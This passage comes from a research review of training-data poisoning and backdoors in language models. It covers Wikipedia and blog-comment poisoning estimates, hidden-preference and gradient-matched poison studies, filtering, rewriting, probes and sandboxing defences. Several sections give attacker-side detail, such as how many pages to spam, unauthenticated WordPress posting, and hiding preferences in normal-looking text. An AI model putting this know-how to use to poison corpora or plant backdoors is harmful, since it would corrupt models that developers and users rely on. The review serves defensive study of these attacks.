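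Hu and colleagues saw no such increase, probably because their planted command did nothing to help the agent solve its tasks. Similarly, *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of coding agents with backdoors from fine-tuning, reports that a short period of clean RL left attack success nearly unchanged, at 94.8% before and 96.2% after in a 4B model. RL can also undo bad training that lowers reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), models that had learned faulty reasoning for school mathematics recovered almost all their accuracy after RL. That study did not involve backdoors, but together these results suggest that RL strengthens a planted behaviour that raises reward, weakens one that lowers it, and has little effect on others.

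Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can have a similar effect. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users with a particular first name. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise.

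Longer training does not explain the change, because training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. The researchers think this is because the name and the task always appeared together in the poisoned data, so that data didn't teach the model to connect German with the name. The clean lists showed the same task without the name or the subtle traces of the German-speaking model, and this contrast taught the model the connection.

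The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the name from the poisoned examples, and it required a minimum number of them. It was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poison in task and format, while unrelated instructions weakened it. Most of a web corpus does not resemble any given poisoned example, so ordinary pre-training data may not provide the contrast.

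## Could an attacker poison a real training corpus, and what can developers do?

An outsider could probably get enough text into a web corpus to plant a simple backdoor. Supplying 0.1% of the corpus, the rate used in most of the 2024 experiments, looks much harder than Zhang and colleagues suggested. Developers have several defences, but each stops only some kinds of poison. Researchers have tested many of these defences only on fine-tuning data.

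### The Wikipedia calculation

Zhang and colleagues based their case for 0.1% on Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker who timed edits to land just before a snapshot could alter at least 6.5% of the English edition. Zhang and colleagues put Wikipedia's share of OLMo's pre-training data at 4.3%, which gives:

6.5% × 4.3% ≈ 0.28% of the training data

The 4.3% figure for Wikipedia's share of OLMo's corpus is probably a misreading. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes the corpus, lists 4.3 billion tokens from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks out of 3,059 billion, or 0.14%. This lowers the attacker's share to about 0.009%, less than a tenth of the rate that Zhang and colleagues wanted to justify. Wikipedia's real share may have been higher, because developers often repeat it during training and other websites copy its articles,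 but OLMo's developers would have had to repeat it about 30 times to reach 4.3%.

Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus for the newer Olmo 3 models. That is roughly half the 0.14% that Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up in the original Dolma. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 4.3%, which counts tokens. An attacker who altered 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents would affect about 0.004% of the documents in Dolma 3.

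Even rewriting all of Wikipedia might not be enough to poison 0.1% of a modern corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its main pre-training mix contains 5.9 trillion tokens. An attacker would need to poison 5.9 billion of them, which is more than all the Wikipedia and Wikibooks text in the original Dolma.

Even this small share is more than enough for a simple backdoor, because the amount of poison such a backdoor needs does not grow with the corpus. Souly and colleagues planted their gibberish backdoor with 420,000 tokens, and 6.5% of the Wikipedia text in Dolma is about 280 million tokens. That is too little, however, for the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested only at 0.1% of the training data.

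### Poison in public comments

Most web text comes from ordinary websites, and many of these let visitors post comments. Graf and colleagues developed HalfLife, an analysis that estimates how likely a planted comment is to end up in a training corpus. It multiplies three probabilities: that a page accepts comments, that the comment remains after software extracts the page's text, and that the page then passes the developer's filters.

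The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a recent crawl by Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages. They replaced real comments with poison in saved copies of these pages, then ran the copies through the tools used for Dolma 3. Text extraction, which strips out menus and other clutter, kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed all the filters.

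0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, an attacker would have to try:

250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

Only about 6,500 of those pages would have comment sections, so the attacker would post about 6,500 comments. Software can post them automatically. On a private copy of WordPress, the most common comment platform, all three automated methods the researchers tried could post without an account.

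The wording of the comment made little difference. Pages with genuine comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with poison. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 revise its comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. The filters score the whole page, so a short comment has little effect on a long article's score. The choice of page matters more. One filter removes non-English pages, and it rejected about 60% of the pages that reached it, so an attacker who posted only on English pages would do better than average.

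Other parts of the estimate make the attack look easier. The 3.4% includes sites that require an account. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23% accepted posts without an account. An attacker who posted only without an account would have to try about 820,000 pages. The researchers also did not post on real websites, to avoid harming them, so the estimate leaves out spam filters and moderators who delete comments. The estimate also uses one openly published set of filters, while commercial developers may crawl and filter differently.

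It is also doubtful that the target of 250 documents applies to comments, because it comes from Souly and colleagues, who used much longer documents. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text matters, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments to reach 420,000 tokens, and would have to try posting on more than 6 million pages. An automated campaign could still conceivably do this, but it would be much harder to hide.

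Graf and colleagues found that advertising text does not reach the corpus, although buying ads looks like an easier way for an attacker to place text on thousands of sites. They examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty, because ads load only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl does not run it. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but usually with a separate embedded page that the text extractor cannot read. The little text that did appear came from the advertising platforms, not from advertisers.

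### Quality and toxicity filters

Developers discard most of the text they crawl, mainly to improve the model. Zhang and colleagues added their poison to a corpus that had already been filtered, so their experiments do not show how much of the poison the filters would have caught. They expected a toxicity filter to find some of the jailbreaking examples and a perplexity filter to find gibberish. They thought the poison for context extraction and belief manipulation would usually pass because it is ordinary English.

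Removing duplicates might have caught more of the poison than the researchers expected. Soldaini and colleagues deleted exact copies of web paragraphs, and the belief poison probably repeated each exchange hundreds of times. An attacker can avoid exact copies by having a language model write many versions of the text, as Hu and colleagues did for their command-line backdoor.

Stricter filters leave less training data. Soldaini and colleagues tried two thresholds for removing hateful and sexual text from Dolma. The strict one removed 29–35% of the text and generally produced better models, but they chose the permissive one, which removed 5.5–7.3%, because they needed more tokens. Strict filters also remove some kinds of text more than others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that aggressive filtering can remove minority dialects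 and specialised technical writing.

Hu and colleagues argue that a filter needs to find nearly all the poison, because a small amount is enough for an attack to work. But even an imperfect filter forces the attacker to plant more documents. If 250 poisoned documents must survive and the filter catches 99%, the attacker has to plant 25,000.

Filters designed to find poison have not done well so far, at least on fine-tuning data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of three programs that detect unusual text and a language model that judged the quality of each example. The data contained 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones, and most configurations found none of the poison.

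### Why searching for the bad behaviour can fail

A developer who searches the corpus for examples of a particular behaviour could miss the poisoned data, because a model can learn a response that appears nowhere in its training data. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Winter Soldier*. They chose a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and calculated how training on the pair would change a model's parameters. They then used an optimisation program to find other token sequences that would push the parameters in nearly the same direction, and added only those sequences, not the secret pair, to the training data.

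The researchers trained new models from scratch on data containing less than 0.005% of this poison. Given the secret prompt, the models ranked the tokens of the secret response among their most likely predictions. For the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the probability of such a close match by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵. Searching the corpus for the secret prompt or response would have found nothing.

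This poison is easy to find in another way, because it reads as a jumble of words and fragments. A public quality classifier marked all of it as low quality. To create the poison, the attacker must also know the model's tokenizer and train a similar model, which the attacker in the 2024 study could not do. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the secret survives post-training. They designed the method for dataset owners who want to prove that a developer used their data, but acknowledge that others could use it to plant harmful behaviour.

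Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, hid a preference in text that reads normally. They told a language model to love a certain target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary requests concisely. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or showed any detectable fondness for it. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still tended to name the target when asked for their favourite. The effect survived all 11 defences they applied to the data, including having a model paraphrase every answer and having a model with a full description of the attack remove suspicious examples.

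An outsider who controls only a tiny share of a web corpus would struggle to do this through pre-training. In the main experiments, the researchers poisoned every fine-tuning example. When they mixed in clean examples, success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number, unlike in the experiments of Souly and colleagues.

### Tracking where text came from

Developers can also judge text by its source. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extracting the text of a page, or filtering them separately from the article. Developers could give less weight to pages that let anyone post, or compare older and newer copies of a page and treat recent additions as riskier. Website owners could require accounts, limit how often people post, and moderate more. About 85% of the pages with comments run on WordPress, so changing its default settings could have a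 large effect.

The researchers did not test these measures. Removing comments would stop the attack they studied, but would also remove useful discussion. Some valuable sources consist almost entirely of user posts. Reddit alone supplied 89 billion tokens of Dolma, about 20 times as much as Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Soldaini and colleagues kept only Reddit comments with at least three votes, but an attacker with several accounts could supply those votes.

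A site's reputation can also be out of date, because an attacker who buys an expired domain takes over an address that developers may already trust. Comparing copies of the page over time would help if the developer has a copy from before the sale.

### Rewriting the corpus

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in clearer prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes poison. They inserted the four kinds of poison from the 2024 study into pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

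| Poison | What had to survive | Share of documents in which it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| Prompt repetition | Word-for-word repetition after the trigger | 1.0% |
| Jailbreaking | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Belief manipulation | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed nearly all the poison that depended on exact wording or strange characters. It kept about two-thirds of the belief claims, because a good paraphrase preserves a text's meaning, including any false statements. The harmful content of the jailbreaking examples survived in 70% of documents, though usually without the trigger.

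These figures describe only the text, because the researchers did not train models on the rewritten pages. They also did not test poison that states a rule in prose, as Hu and colleagues' poison did. A paraphrase might well keep such a rule, particularly if the rewriting model leaves the trigger and the command unchanged as technical details.

Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, did train models on rewritten data, but only in fine-tuning. They tested five backdoors in four models. Without a defence, the models gave harmful answers to an average of 74.6% of triggered prompts. Rewriting the fine-tuning data lowered this to 40.2%, and to 30.7% when the rewriting model also saw similar harmless examples. With the better method, rewriting, training and testing took 38.5% longer in total. Rewriting a whole pre-training corpus would be expensive because it is much larger than a fine-tuning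 set, and a backdoor that still works on about 30% of triggered prompts is dangerous.

### Testing the finished model

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs. A developer could add several, each at a different poisoning rate, and check which still work after post-training. This would show how poison behaves in a full-sized model with commercial post-training, which academic researchers cannot afford to reproduce. Bordt and Pawelczyk's replication was a small experiment of this kind.

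Results from harmless backdoors that a developer plants would apply only to similar backdoors. If a harmless gibberish backdoor disappeared, a planted command or a bias towards a product might still remain. Developers also could not use harmless backdoors to tell whether someone else has poisoned the model, but researchers could use them as known examples for testing detection methods.

Those methods are not yet reliable. One approach is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise from the model's internal activity when a backdoor is active. Halloran and Bhatt cite early work in which probes appeared to detect the backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*, and a later study that found such probes brittle and highly dependent on the poisoning rate. Draganov and colleagues had another model question their poisoned models to look for signs of the hidden preference. This worked only sometimes,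 and less often when the preference needed a trigger.

Another approach blocks suspicious output as the model generates it. In Halloran and Bhatt's comparison, the best method of this kind, CleanGen, reduced harmful answers from 74.6% to 49.0%. But it also made answers almost 100 times slower to generate in their timing test, which is too slow for most commercial services.

### Restricting what an agent can do

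Hu and colleagues consider guarding the agent's actions more practical, since developers cannot guarantee clean data. Their backdoor does harm only if the agent runs the attacker's command, whatever the trigger is. A developer can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the rest of the computer, and give it only the permissions its task requires. The developer can also allow only approved commands, require a person's approval for risky ones, or have a classifier check each command before it runs.

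This is the most promising defence against the command-line backdoor, because it does not require finding the poison or knowing the trigger. Hu and colleagues did not measure how well it works, though. A user who has asked the agent to set up software might approve the attacker's command because it looks like part of the installation. A sandbox with no internet access would stop the download but would also prevent many legitimate tasks.

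Safeguards on a model's actions do not prevent harm caused by the text it writes. A chatbot needs no special permissions to recommend the attacker's product or repeat a false claim.

### Who is most exposed

When developers publish their data and filters, an attacker can see which sources they use and test poison on the filters before posting it. Graf and colleagues list this as a risk but did not establish how much it helps attackers. Their own attempt to improve comments with feedback from public filters failed. Publishing the data also lets outsiders search it for poison. Soldaini and colleagues note that most commercial developers disclose little about their data, so outsiders cannot check it.

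Graf and colleagues also expect greater risk for models in languages with little text on the web, where an attacker could more easily supply a large part of a model's training data on a subject. This probably matters most for belief manipulation, because fewer accurate documents would contradict the false claim. It may matter less for a simple backdoor, which does not need a large share of the corpus.

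An attacker can also target one organisation, as with Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger. The backdoor would then mostly affect people at that organisation, even if people elsewhere used the same model.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

TechRadar's August 2026 article *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing online movement that wants to fill future training data with false or corrupted material until the models become less useful. The article documents the movement's aim, which is not evidence that any released model has changed.

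The persistent backdoors and biases in the studies above all come from models that researchers poisoned themselves. None of these studies confirms a case in which an outsider poisoned a released model's pre-training data and the effect survived post-training. Such a case would be difficult to confirm because a chatbot's false answer could also come from an ordinary mistake, a web page it has just read, or post-training. Investigators would need to find the poison in the training data and show that a similar model trained without it behaves differently. For most commercial models, only the developer could do this, and a backdoor with a secret trigger might never attract attention.

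The activists' goal of making a model worse at everything may also be harder to achieve than planting a single behaviour, and would probably take far more text. The gibberish poison in the 2024 study did not significantly change scores on general benchmarks.
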